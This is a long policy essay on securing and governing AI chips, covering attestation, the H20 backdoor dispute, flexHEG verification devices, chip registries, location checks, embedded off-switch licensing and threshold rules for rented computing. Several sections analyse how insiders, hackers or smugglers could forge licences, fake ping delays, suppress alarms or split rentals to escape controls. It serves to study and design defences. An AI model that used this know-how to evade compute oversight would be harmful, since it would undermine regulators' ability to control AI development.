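Component attestation applies the same idea to the whole server. The network card, the management controller and each GPU sign a statement of their own identity and firmware, and the verifier compares these statements with a list from the factory. This should reveal a network card swapped during shipping. It would not reveal the memory interposers that researchers used against Intel and AMD processors, because interposers sit on the wires and have no identity to report. It would also miss a swap made before the factory wrote its list.

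Two projects have published designs for the root of trust. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed, is a block that chipmakers can build into a larger processor. OpenTitan, led by Google and the British non-profit lowRISC, began as a design for a separate security chip. Because both designs are public, outsiders can search them for mistakes. But reading a design doesn't show that a particular chip matches it, and an open block can confirm the fingerprint of closed firmware without revealing what that firmware does.

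None of these measures detects a malicious insider who can sign. The SolarWinds attack shows that software with a valid signature can still contain malicious code. In 2020, hackers whom the US government identified as Russian foreign intelligence added code to SolarWinds' network-management program while the company's own systems were assembling it. The company signed the result, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The security company FireEye discovered the attack about nine months later while investigating a break-in on its own network.

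An employee with signing authority could do the same with less effort. Measured boot would record the bad firmware's fingerprint, and the verifier would find that fingerprint on the vendor's approved list. If the vendor publishes its source code, outsiders can compile it and check that they get an identical file. That would expose code added while the software was being built, as happened at SolarWinds, but not a flaw that an insider had written into the source code. Such a flaw could easily pass for an honest mistake.

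### China's questions about the H20

The buyer's fear of the seller led to a public dispute over the H20, a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. The US government banned its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the chip and to supply documents.

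The regulator gave two main grounds, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shut-off was already mature. Lawmakers did propose tracking, but neither ground is evidence about what the H20 contains.

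Nvidia denied the same day that its chips had backdoors or gave anyone remote access or control. In a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that any built-in shut-off would be a gift to hackers. It compared such controls to the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip designed to allow government access. Researchers soon found serious flaws in that chip. Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe function, but calls a hardware shut-off a permanent flaw.

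The Chinese state newspaper People's Daily still demanded "convincing security proofs", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. ChinaTalk's *H20 Hate From Official China* recounts that on 9 August an account linked to state television described several backdoors that the H20 could theoretically contain, including altered start-up firmware and a shut-off triggered by physical conditions. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator claimed to have information, but it published no technical finding with its summons, and nobody appears to have published one since.

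Beijing also had commercial reasons to raise doubts. Geopolitechs notes that American officials had said openly that H20 sales could slow Huawei's growth in China. The regulator could fine Nvidia at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), a trivial sum for the company, but a 2023 security review had led some Chinese companies to drop the American memory maker Micron. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports, citing unnamed sources, that within two weeks of the summons Chinese authorities had told a range of companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The fear may still have been sincere, because a government that had read about Crypto AG would not need much evidence to be suspicious.

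Nvidia's distinction between optional software and forced controls has also become harder to defend since the company made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. However, the tool is disclosed and only observes, so it is not a backdoor in the sense that Nvidia denied.

### Why a secret tracker and a backdoor look alike

A secret tracker and a backdoor need much the same parts: hidden code with deep access to the chip, a key that the buyer does not hold, and a way to receive a command and send something back. If a buyer sees a chip send 64 encrypted bytes to an address in California, those bytes might contain a serial number and a location, or part of a stolen password, and only someone with the key can tell which.

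Testing can find a backdoor but cannot prove that a chip has none, because a hidden function may send nothing for years. If the function activates only when it receives a secret 128-bit number, a buyer trying a billion numbers a second would need about $10^{22}$ years to try them all.

Firmware without a backdoor doesn't fully reassure the buyer either, because the vendor can sign a new version later. Nvidia reportedly builds 10 to 40 small management processors into each GPU, and at least one can access everything in it, including the memory controllers, according to Petrie and Aarne (2025) in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. This is ordinary engineering, because something has to manage the chip, but it means the hardware a backdoor would need is already there.

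Nvidia could offer to show Chinese experts its designs and source code. Britain tried a similar arrangement with Huawei from 2010, when a centre funded by Huawei and staffed by people with British security clearance began examining the company's equipment. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre's engineers couldn't confirm that the source code they had read produced the software running in British networks. British officials blamed the defects they found on poor engineering rather than the Chinese state, but they needed years of privileged access to reach that conclusion.

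### A device that both sides can inspect

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are an attempt to build a device that rivals could trust without trusting its maker. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea from a concept by co-author David Dalrymple. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work. The device would let a developer prove a claim about its computing, such as that it trained no model above an agreed size, without revealing the model, data or code.

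A buyer country might accept such a device in return for easier access to chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable checks could reduce the need for broad export controls, but add that governments might demand extremely high confidence before loosening any.

The central part is the guarantee processor, a small computer beside the AI chip. In the most ambitious design, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through it. It counts operations, checks compliance with the agreed rule on the device and signs a short statement of the result. It also encrypts outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it, and can thereby control which chips work together. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of the H100's capacity.

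The processor would ideally also catch an AI chip that misreports its work. It could do this by repeating a small share of the chip's calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, enough to keep up with one of the chip's 192 computing units.

"Flexible" means that the rules can change, but only when a group chosen in advance signs the update. The group could be the owner alone or several governments. With several signers, one corrupt employee could no longer approve malicious firmware alone, but this protection would be weak if the other signers approved updates without examining them.

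In a FlexHEG, a tamper-responsive enclosure surrounds the two processors, like those that already protect some cryptographic cards. The enclosure may need to do more than erase keys, because a smuggler could still use a chip that had lost its identity. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider ways to destroy the chip, such as a burst of high voltage, tiny fuses throughout the silicon, or a reactive material that burns it. The tamper sensors would be separate from the guarantee processor so that no remote command could trigger them.

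A milder alternative is to erase firmware that the chip needs to run. Petrie and Aarne note that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak that firmware, and one copy would be enough to revive every disabled chip. They also think states can probably break the best enclosures available today, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. Since a flexHEG meant for treaties has to resist states, this is the least finished part of the proposal.

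### How would rivals check it?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that experts from both sides review the design together and make the designers justify every choice. They mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had hidden weaknesses in two encryption standards. One of these, the DES cipher of the 1970s, shows how hard the judgement can be. The NSA had helped to change some of its number tables, and many people suspected a backdoor. Around 1990 academics discovered a new kind of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. The tables had been public throughout, yet outsiders had needed some 15 years to recognise them as a protection. (The cipher's short key, which the NSA had also favoured, really was a weakness.)

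If joint design fails, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different answers. Neither bloc could then secretly approve a forbidden job, but either could shut off the other's AI chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Three processors with a majority vote would avoid this if no bloc controlled two of them, so the blocs would need a third supplier that both trusted.

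Even if the design is open, factories might not follow it. Aarne and Petrie want representatives of each bloc at every production site, background checks on staff, and tests by someone other than the manufacturer. Finished devices would go to customers at random, so that an insider who had altered a batch could not steer it to a chosen buyer. Inspectors would also test perhaps one device in a thousand in detail, and compare the silicon in some of those devices with the published design.

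If inspectors pick a share $p$ of the devices at random and an attacker has altered $n$ of them, the chance of picking at least one altered device is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Altered devices | Chance of picking at least one when $p$ = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered device they pick. If they overlook half of the alterations, the chance of catching an attacker with 1,000 altered devices falls from 63% to 39%. A 95% chance of picking at least one of 100 altered devices requires a larger sample, about 3% of production. For 100,000 AI chips at $30,000 each, destructive tests on that sample would use up about $90 million worth of chips. Testing guarantee processors before anyone attaches them to AI chips would be much cheaper, though it would miss later tampering.

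How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. Secretly training a very large model takes many altered devices, so sampling has a good chance of catching the attempt. Stealing a model from inside the system may take only one altered device, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, and a sample of one in a thousand would almost certainly miss it. Sampling matters less for a change to the chip's design, which would appear on every chip, so one careful scan could reveal it.

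### Cost, readiness and early compromises

Petrie and Aarne estimate that developing a working version outside the chip companies would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate projects add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts. They give no firm price per chip, but they roughly guess that buyers would tolerate a price increase of 1–2% in ordinary use, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with strong political support. On a $30,000 chip, 5% would be $1,500, which would have to cover the processor, the enclosure and any extra cooling.

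| Way of adding flexHEG | Estimated time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update or added components | 2–4 years, if they fit existing servers easily | Relies on limited existing security, or on parts that an attacker may be able to detach |
| Built into new AI chips | 3.7–7.9 years until older chips no longer matter for frontier AI | Needs the chipmaker's help; outsiders find a deeply integrated design harder to audit |

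The estimates date from April 2025, and Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. Even if a full effort had started immediately, the faster route would have finished between 2027 and 2029. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing or reprogramming the network card, because other companies can make it and it already handles the traffic between servers. A prototype measures an AI chip's power use, but it is far from the complete design.

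Early versions would lack much of what makes the idea attractive to rivals. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues expect that one network card might serve a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras instead of a purpose-built enclosure. No foreign inspector would have watched the factory. They accept such a system would not be entirely trustworthy and suggest using it temporarily, alongside inspections and ordinary intelligence work.

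They also conclude that Dalrymple's original vision is probably infeasible, at least at first. He imagined a device reliable enough to enforce agreed rules without reporting to anyone, with rules that would forbid later updates from adding surveillance. But a chip can't observe its user's intentions, and nobody yet knows how to define a "backdoor" precisely enough for firmware to reject every update that contains one. A version that stops working unless its owner installs regular updates would also give whoever signs those updates power over the owner's chips.

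For that reason, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues think a device that only verifies claims and never forces an update would best serve the original aim. It would remove much of the danger that China raised over the H20, because a foreign government could not use the update system to shut the chips down. But early devices would need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors need a register of owners and locations, so a Chinese buyer would have to disclose where its chips are, the information it feared the H20 might report secretly.

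## Could an attacker turn tracking or shut-off functions into a weapon?

A register of chip owners and locations could also help someone who wants to rob or destroy a data centre. Location services and off-switches carry a similar risk, because anyone who takes one over gains whatever power it gives the regulator, but the possible damage differs a great deal.

| Function | What a hacker or insider could do | Who would suffer | Recovery |
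|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Copy customers' names, addresses and chip counts; change entries | Every listed owner | Backups can correct false entries, but nobody can undo a theft |
| Location service | Flag lawful chips; hide diverted ones | Owners under false suspicion; the regulator. The chips keep running | Repeat the checks from landmarks the attacker doesn't control |
| Off-switch | Stop lawful chips; license diverted ones | Potentially everyone whose chips trust the same signing key | Issue new licences, if the keys survive |

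### What a stolen registry would reveal

A cloud company could use a stolen registry to learn how fast its competitors were expanding. Smugglers could use it to see which resellers handled large orders, and might choose their next partner on that basis.

The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* stresses that companies would hold the location data, with no live feed to government agencies. But Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* quotes a clause of the 2025 bill that would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user. Leaving the data with companies avoids a central government database, but that may not help much.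 Kellerman puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip design market at 70% to 95%, so Nvidia's own records would be nearly as valuable to a thief.

Tracking data now has real military value, though that value is easy to exaggerate. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes this as the first military attack on public cloud infrastructure. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later. Amazon had restored five computing services at each, while more than 130 remained disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain.

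Iran struck Amazon data centres without a chip registry. Large data centres are hard to hide, an IT professor says in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that in April an Iranian officer threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in Abu Dhabi with a video that cut from a blurred satellite view to sharp night-vision footage. A list of addresses would give an attacker little extra help in finding sites like these. Ping-based location estimates would help even less, because an error of 50 miles is far too large for aiming a drone.

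Iran apparently knew much less about what the buildings were used for. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether US or Israeli forces used them, and cloud companies don't publish where each customer's work runs. A registry that matched addresses to chip counts and end users would give an attacker some of this missing information. It could show which of a dozen similar warehouses held 20,000 AI chips, or reveal a small site that nobody had photographed. More money is also at stake at AI sites than at the cloud centres Iran hit, since The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of AI sites at $50 billion or more per gigawatt of capacity. A regulator could reduce the risk by keeping street addresses in a separate system and releasing them one at a time for inspections.

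Changing the registry may be more useful to an attacker than copying it. An insider could mark a diverted chip as scrapped, while a hostile state might make thousands of lawful chips look stolen. The regulator could undo a sudden mass change by restoring last week's backup. A clerk who altered five entries a week for a year would be harder to catch, because by then most of the backups would contain false entries.

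### False alarms and silenced alarms

A hacked location service can't stop a chip by itself, but it can waste inspectors' time. Suppose smugglers have diverted 40 of 100,000 chips, and the service flags those 40 along with 100 lawful ones. If BIS investigates 50 of the 140 flags at random, it should find about 14 diverted chips. If an attacker adds 5,000 false flags, 50 random investigations would find about 0.4 diverted chips on average, and would probably find none.

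An attacker could trigger false flags without any chip's secret key by slowing the traffic to a data centre. BIS would soon notice 5,000 new flags, so the attacker would mainly gain a few weeks of confusion, which might be long enough to move a large shipment.

Suppressing alarms would attract less attention than triggering false ones. A hacker who can edit the tracking service's results could record that a missing chip replied on time, without having to fake its signature. The regulator could test for this by secretly keeping a few of its own chips in the wrong places and checking that the service flags them. An insider who knew which chips they were would leave those flags alone, so very few people should have the list. Physical inspections also help, and TechRadar reports that Nvidia plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. If an inspector finds an empty rack where the service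 shows 500 chips, the chips are missing and the service also has a problem.

False alarms become much more dangerous if the chip acts on them automatically. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025, quoted in Kellerman) suggests that a chip could deactivate itself or limit its functions after moving to an unauthorised area. At fibre speed, an extra 10 ms on each round trip makes a chip look about 1,000 km further away. If chips deactivated automatically, anyone who could cause that delay might shut down a lawful data centre without stealing any keys.

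### How an embedded off-switch would work

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each AI chip. Each block independently controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and refuses to do its part.
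2. The block generates a random number 128 bits long.
3. A controller on the chip collects the numbers from all the blocks and sends them to a licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
4. The authority signs each number with its secret key. The signature is the licence.
5. The block checks the signature with a public key wired permanently into its circuits. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
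6. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation, and stops its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero.

The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a smuggled chip in a shielded building with no internet connection. Fresh random numbers prevent an owner from reusing an old licence. The blocks in this main design hold no secrets, so a laboratory that read out the silicon would learn only the public key, which cannot be used to sign anything.

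To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. Petrie wants the design to withstand a secret $1 billion project to unlock more than 10,000 chips. For 10,000 chips, that is $100,000 each, over three times what a chip costs, so most smugglers would give up long before spending that much. A state might keep going, and Petrie treats resisting a state as a more ambitious goal.

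None of this has been built yet. Petrie expects new chips to take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace older ones. He acknowledges that a flaw in the blocks could stop lawful chips from working.

The blocks cannot detect their location either. A smuggled server in Shenzhen could send its random numbers to its official owner in Bangkok, who would forward them to the authority and send back the licences. The authority would need a location check, an inspector or an informant to find out that the chip had moved. An attacker who had corrupted the location service could therefore obtain licences for diverted chips, or cause the authority to refuse licences for lawful chips.

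### How long should a licence last?

Petrie assumes two licences per block per day in a footnote estimating how many random numbers the blocks would use. If this were the actual schedule, each licence would last about 12 hours. A diverted chip would stop within that time if the authority refused to renew its licence, but so would every lawful chip if the authority's servers failed, because a block cannot distinguish a refusal from a broken connection.

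Suppose a licence lasts $L$ hours and the chip renews it every $R$ hours, each time returning to a full $L$. When renewals stop, for whatever reason, the time $t$ that the chip has left satisfies

$$L-R \le t \le L.$$

The table assumes renewal every 12 hours. When $L$ and $R$ are both 12 hours, some chips stop almost immediately and the average chip lasts six hours. A longer $L$ gives lawful owners more time to wait out a failure, but it also lets a revoked chip keep running for the same extra time.

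| Licence life | Time left when renewals stop | Most that 10,000 revoked chips could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0–12 hours | 120,000 chip-hours |
| 3 days | 2.5–3 days | 720,000 chip-hours |
| 7 days | 6.5–7 days | 1.68 million chip-hours |
| 30 days | 29.5–30 days | 7.2 million chip-hours |

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, its main model of late 2024. Under 12-hour licences, 10,000 revoked chips could do about 4% of that work before stopping. Under 30-day licences, they could do all of it twice.

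Elsewhere in the paper, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give operators time to restore a connection or carry the numbers out on a storage device. Three days seems a better compromise than 12 hours because it would cover a failure over a weekend. The extra computing that a smuggled chip could do under the longer licence is small compared with what it does in the months before anyone notices it.

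A longer licence would not help a chip that restarts, because the allowance returns to zero at power-on. If 1% of 100,000 chips restart each day for repairs or updates (an invented rate), a three-day licensing failure would stop about 3,000 of them, even if their licences had weeks left. An attacker who disrupted the licensing service and then a data centre's electricity could stop the whole site at once. The reset does make smuggling harder, because a smuggler who switches off a server to ship it loses any allowance it had left.

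The hours are also approximate, because the blocks count operations rather than time. A 12-hour licence would last a day on a chip running at half speed. Each valid licence also adds to the allowance, so an owner who obtained ten in one afternoon might run the chip for five days. The authority would have to limit how many licences each chip could receive.

### Protecting the power to sign

Petrie's footnote assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each. If each block needed two licences a day, the authority would have to produce two billion signatures daily, or about 23,000 a second. No official could look at each one, and the authority could not keep the signing key in a vault.

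It could keep a master key offline and use it only to approve working keys that expire after, say, a week. A hacker who stole a working key could then issue licences for diverted chips for at most a week, though those licences would remain valid until they expired. The blocks would need some extra circuitry to check both keys.

Petrie's main protection against theft is to divide the signing power among $n$ independent parties and require signatures from $k$ of them for each licence. A thief then has to control $k$ signers to forge a licence, and an attacker has to control or disable $n-k+1$ signers to stop all licences. For a given $n$, raising $k$ therefore makes forgery harder but a shutdown easier.

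| Signatures needed, out of five signers | Signers an attacker needs to forge a licence | Signers an attacker needs to stop all licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Three out of five is the obvious choice if both kinds of failure are equally bad. The signers also need to be independent in practice, because if all five run the same software, a single flaw could compromise them all.

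Petrie adds separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key doesn't affect them all, and encrypted backups in several places, in case someone tries to destroy the keys. He does not discuss rate limits, public signing logs or a local override, but a designer could add all of them.

| Safeguard | Outside hacker | Rogue employee | Government ordering misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent signers | Must break into several organisations | Must recruit people at other signers | Stopped only if enough signers are abroad and refuse |
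| Offline master key | Cannot steal it over a network | Stopped if nobody can use it alone | Not stopped; can order the keepers to use it |
| Rate limits | Slowed, unless he controls the limit | Slowed, unless he can change the limit | Not stopped; can order a higher limit |
| Public log | Exposed afterwards | Exposed afterwards, which may deter him | Exposed, but not stopped |
| Local override | Cannot keep lawful chips off | Cannot keep lawful chips off | Stopped while the override works |

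A rate limit might allow the authority to refuse renewals to only 100 chips a day without extra approval. A rogue employee would then need 500 days to stop 50,000 chips. But a hacker who took the licensing servers offline would block every renewal without exceeding the limit, so a rate limit helps mostly against insiders.

A public log lists every licence that the authority has issued or refused. If each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, nobody can delete an entry without being detected. The authority would have to identify chips by codes that only each chip's owner could recognise, or the log would reveal much of the registry.

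A local override would let an owner run a chip for a while without a licence. A single seven-day override that left a permanent mark on the chip might keep a hospital's systems running while the authority recovered. Smugglers would get the same seven days, which is perhaps acceptable once, but a renewable override would defeat the purpose of the off-switch.

These measures offer little protection against a government that controls all the signers. If the signers are all American companies and agencies, one legal order could reach them all. If three of the five were in other countries, the US government could neither license nor stop chips on its own, so it would be reluctant to agree to that arrangement.

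Attacks by outside hackers are getting cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in 2026 that leading models could carry out increasingly long hacking tasks without human help. Skilled labour makes up much of the cost of breaking into a registry, a location service or a signing server, so cost estimates from a few years ago are probably too high. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, though a small agency may be slow to fix them. Offline keys and chips' physical defences should lose less of their value, because an attacker still needs physical access to them.

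### Should any government hold the switch?

Nvidia objects that a built-in kill switch is a single point of failure, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The company lists MRI scanners, air-traffic radar, casino machines and game consoles among the things that depend on its GPUs. That list makes the danger sound broader than it is, because an export off-switch would presumably go only into data-centre AI chips, though hospitals and banks rent those chips too.

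Amazon's experience supports Nvidia's worry about single failures. AP notes that earlier software faults at Amazon Web Services caused outages around the world, while the Iranian drones caused only local ones. A failure of the licensing authority would also have worldwide effects, though it would be quicker to repair than a burnt building if the keys survived.

Petrie's thousands of blocks don't solve this problem, because they all depend on the same authority. They also make recovery harder, because an owner whose lawful chips have stopped would have to get past as many blocks as a smuggler would. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would never work again.

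Kellerman is more concerned about deliberate use by the United States. He thinks letting BIS, or companies acting for it, track and disable chips would transfer enormous power to one country. His example is the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. It has no kill switch, but its need for constant maintenance, software updates and intelligence data that flow through the United States has been enough to worry European governments. An off-switch in chips would make the dependence much more direct, and Kellerman thinks Washington could plausibly order companies to use it in wartime.

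He also expects the power to fade if China develops good alternatives to Nvidia's chips, because buyers who fear an off-switch could then buy those instead. China's reaction to the H20 suggests that even a suspected off-switch can reduce sales.

The case for enforcement is that tracking can locate a smuggled chip but cannot stop it from working. A smuggler's customer in Shenzhen can keep using a chip for years after a ping has located it. In 2025 Representative Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, covers tracking but does not require kill switches. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that Foster will propose operating licences in 2027, with each advanced processor checking its licence before it connects. He has not yet introduced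 that bill, so it is still undecided how long a licence would last and who would sign it.

A working off-switch would probably hurt smugglers more than any other control. Few Chinese buyers would pay the reported $1 million for a B300 server that might stop working in three days, and without those sales smugglers would have little money to bribe insiders. Nvidia and Kellerman do not really answer this point, and Foster has not yet answered theirs. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends more on who can stop all the licences, and how long everyone else would have to react, than on how well the blocks resist tampering.

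### Sabotage as a policy

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments may deliberately rely on the threat of sabotage to deter each other. In their view, a state that races to build AI far more capable than humans threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails, because it might lose control of the system or keep control and dominate everyone else. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, which should make every state more cautious. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and claim that it already describes the position of the leading powers.

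The sabotage could range from covert hacking that degrades a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is the best-known precedent for covert sabotage. To keep the threats under control, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend setting clear steps of escalation, being more open about what happens inside data centres, and building the centres far from cities.

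A government that accepted this argument would want to know where its rivals' chips were and to have access to any off-switch in them. It would also have reason to leave known weaknesses unfixed. The deterrence might not stay mutual, because China's data centres hold many American-designed chips while American data centres hold few Chinese ones. If an American authority held the licences, the United States could stop part of China's computing while losing almost nothing itself, and China would have no equivalent power.

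Kellerman cites a reply by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. There are good reasons to doubt that it would, mainly because deterrence requires each side to see what the other is doing. Satellites detect a missile launch within minutes, and its meaning is clear, but an AI project has no equivalent moment, and a software breakthrough might not change anything visible outside the building. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the problems without a clear technical solution. A state that cannot tell when its rival has gone too far may attack a harmless project, or wait until an attack is useless.

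The Iranian strikes give mixed evidence on whether sabotage would work. They disabled data centres for months, which suggests physical attacks are effective. But Amazon told its customers to move their work to other regions, and an AI developer with a saved copy of a half-trained model could try to do the same. The developer would need another site with tens of thousands of free chips, which is much harder to find than spare servers for a banking app. Sabotage would therefore probably delay a large project without ending it, but a delay might be enough for a state that only wanted time to catch up.

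Off-switches would create a new way for deterrence to fail by accident. Suppose a faulty update stopped an American licensing service during a crisis over Taiwan, and data centres across Asia went down within 12 hours. Governments there would have to decide whether the cause was a fault, a hack or an order from Washington, even though the chips would behave the same way in each case.

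## Can monitoring of computing use withstand a dishonest operator?

Location checks and off-switches are aimed mainly at chips that have moved. A Chinese company can instead rent chips without moving them. For example, its engineers in Shanghai can send jobs to a data centre in Malaysia, where every chip is in its declared rack and answers each ping on time with its own key.

For years it was unclear whether US export rules restricted the sale of computing capacity. BIS had once advised that its regulations did not cover such sales, because the seller ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from listed countries more than 12 million units of total processing performance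 (TPP). The list covers Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so the rule also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

### What 12 million units amounts to

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. If a chip can do this $R$ trillion times a second at its peak, on numbers $b$ bits long, then

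$$\mathrm{TPP} = 2 \times R \times b.$$

The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition in each step as separate operations. Including $b$ stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion of these steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. A group of 757 H100s is under the threshold at 11,984,824, while a group of 758 exceeds it at 12,000,656. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) does the same calculation for other chips.

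| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is low by regulatory standards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 758 H100s in 95 servers use about one megawatt before cooling.

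A cluster of 757 H100s is still enough to train a serious model. DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 757 H100s running continuously would supply in about five months if they did as much work per hour as the chips DeepSeek used. The threshold also seems to depend only on capacity, regardless of how long the chips are used. Renting 800 H100s for a week would exceed it, but renting 757 for a year would not, even though that would provide nearly 50 times as many chip-hours.

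### Splitting the rental

A Chinese company that wanted 3,000 H100s could rent 750 at each of four unrelated data centres. Each would provide about 11.9 million TPP, just under the threshold, so the company might not have to hide its name.

The rule counts "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster explains that the term covers separate sites that pool their computing and data over a network, even if their only connection is digital. That should catch an operator who runs four buildings as one cloud. It is less clear whether the rule covers four unrelated operators whose sites are connected only by a customer's software. Training one model across distant sites is slow because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but the customer could run separate experiments at each site without connecting them.

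An older control may limit this kind of splitting. BIS now says that since 2023 exporters have also needed a licence if a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's total computing power. The law firms' summaries mention no minimum size for this test. To avoid needing a licence under it, each of the four sites would therefore need the equivalent of at least 1,500 H100s in total, with other customers using the rest. A smuggler's associates could set up four small data centres much more easily than find four large ones with real customers, so the 50% test may do more to prevent splitting than the definition of linked sites.

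BIS's authority over rented computing is also uncertain. WilmerHale says BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control rented computing. The House of Representatives passed the bill, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable".

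The customer could also rent all 3,000 chips at one site through several intermediaries with no visible Chinese connection, and an operator who believed them would count no restricted use. The rule therefore requires ownership checks that cover direct and indirect ownership or control. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a Singaporean firm's use still counts as restricted, even if the firm has no Chinese owners, when it is training a model for a Chinese client. This closes the gap only if the operator discovers a contract between two other companies, both of which may want to conceal it.

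Two exceptions are easier to use openly. Chips in a US data centre have not been exported, so the rule does not cover renting them to a Chinese company. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems choose the products or videos that an app shows its users. A customer could run recommendations by day and train a language model at night on the same chips. The exemption would then no longer apply, but the customer's name, the number of chips and their location would still match the report, so BIS would need some evidence about the jobs themselves to detect the change.

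An operator's duties continue after delivery. WilmerHale notes that they apply to whoever possesses the chips, even a data centre that had no part in importing them. A site that starts serving restricted customers above the threshold needs its own authorisation, and sites that already did so have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Honest operators will presumably apply, giving BIS a useful list of large Chinese rentals, but a dishonest operator may change the customer's name in its files to avoid applying.

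### What an operator's insiders control

Most of the evidence under this rule comes from the operator's own staff. Sales staff record who the customer is. A program called a scheduler assigns jobs to chips and keeps a log, which its administrators can edit. Network engineers decide which servers can communicate, and the site manager decides which rooms an inspector sees.

| What insiders control | How they could misuse it | Outside evidence that might expose them |
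|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Name a front company; leave out its owner | Bank payments, company registers |
| Job logs | Shorten a job or assign it to another customer | Electricity use, measurements of network traffic |
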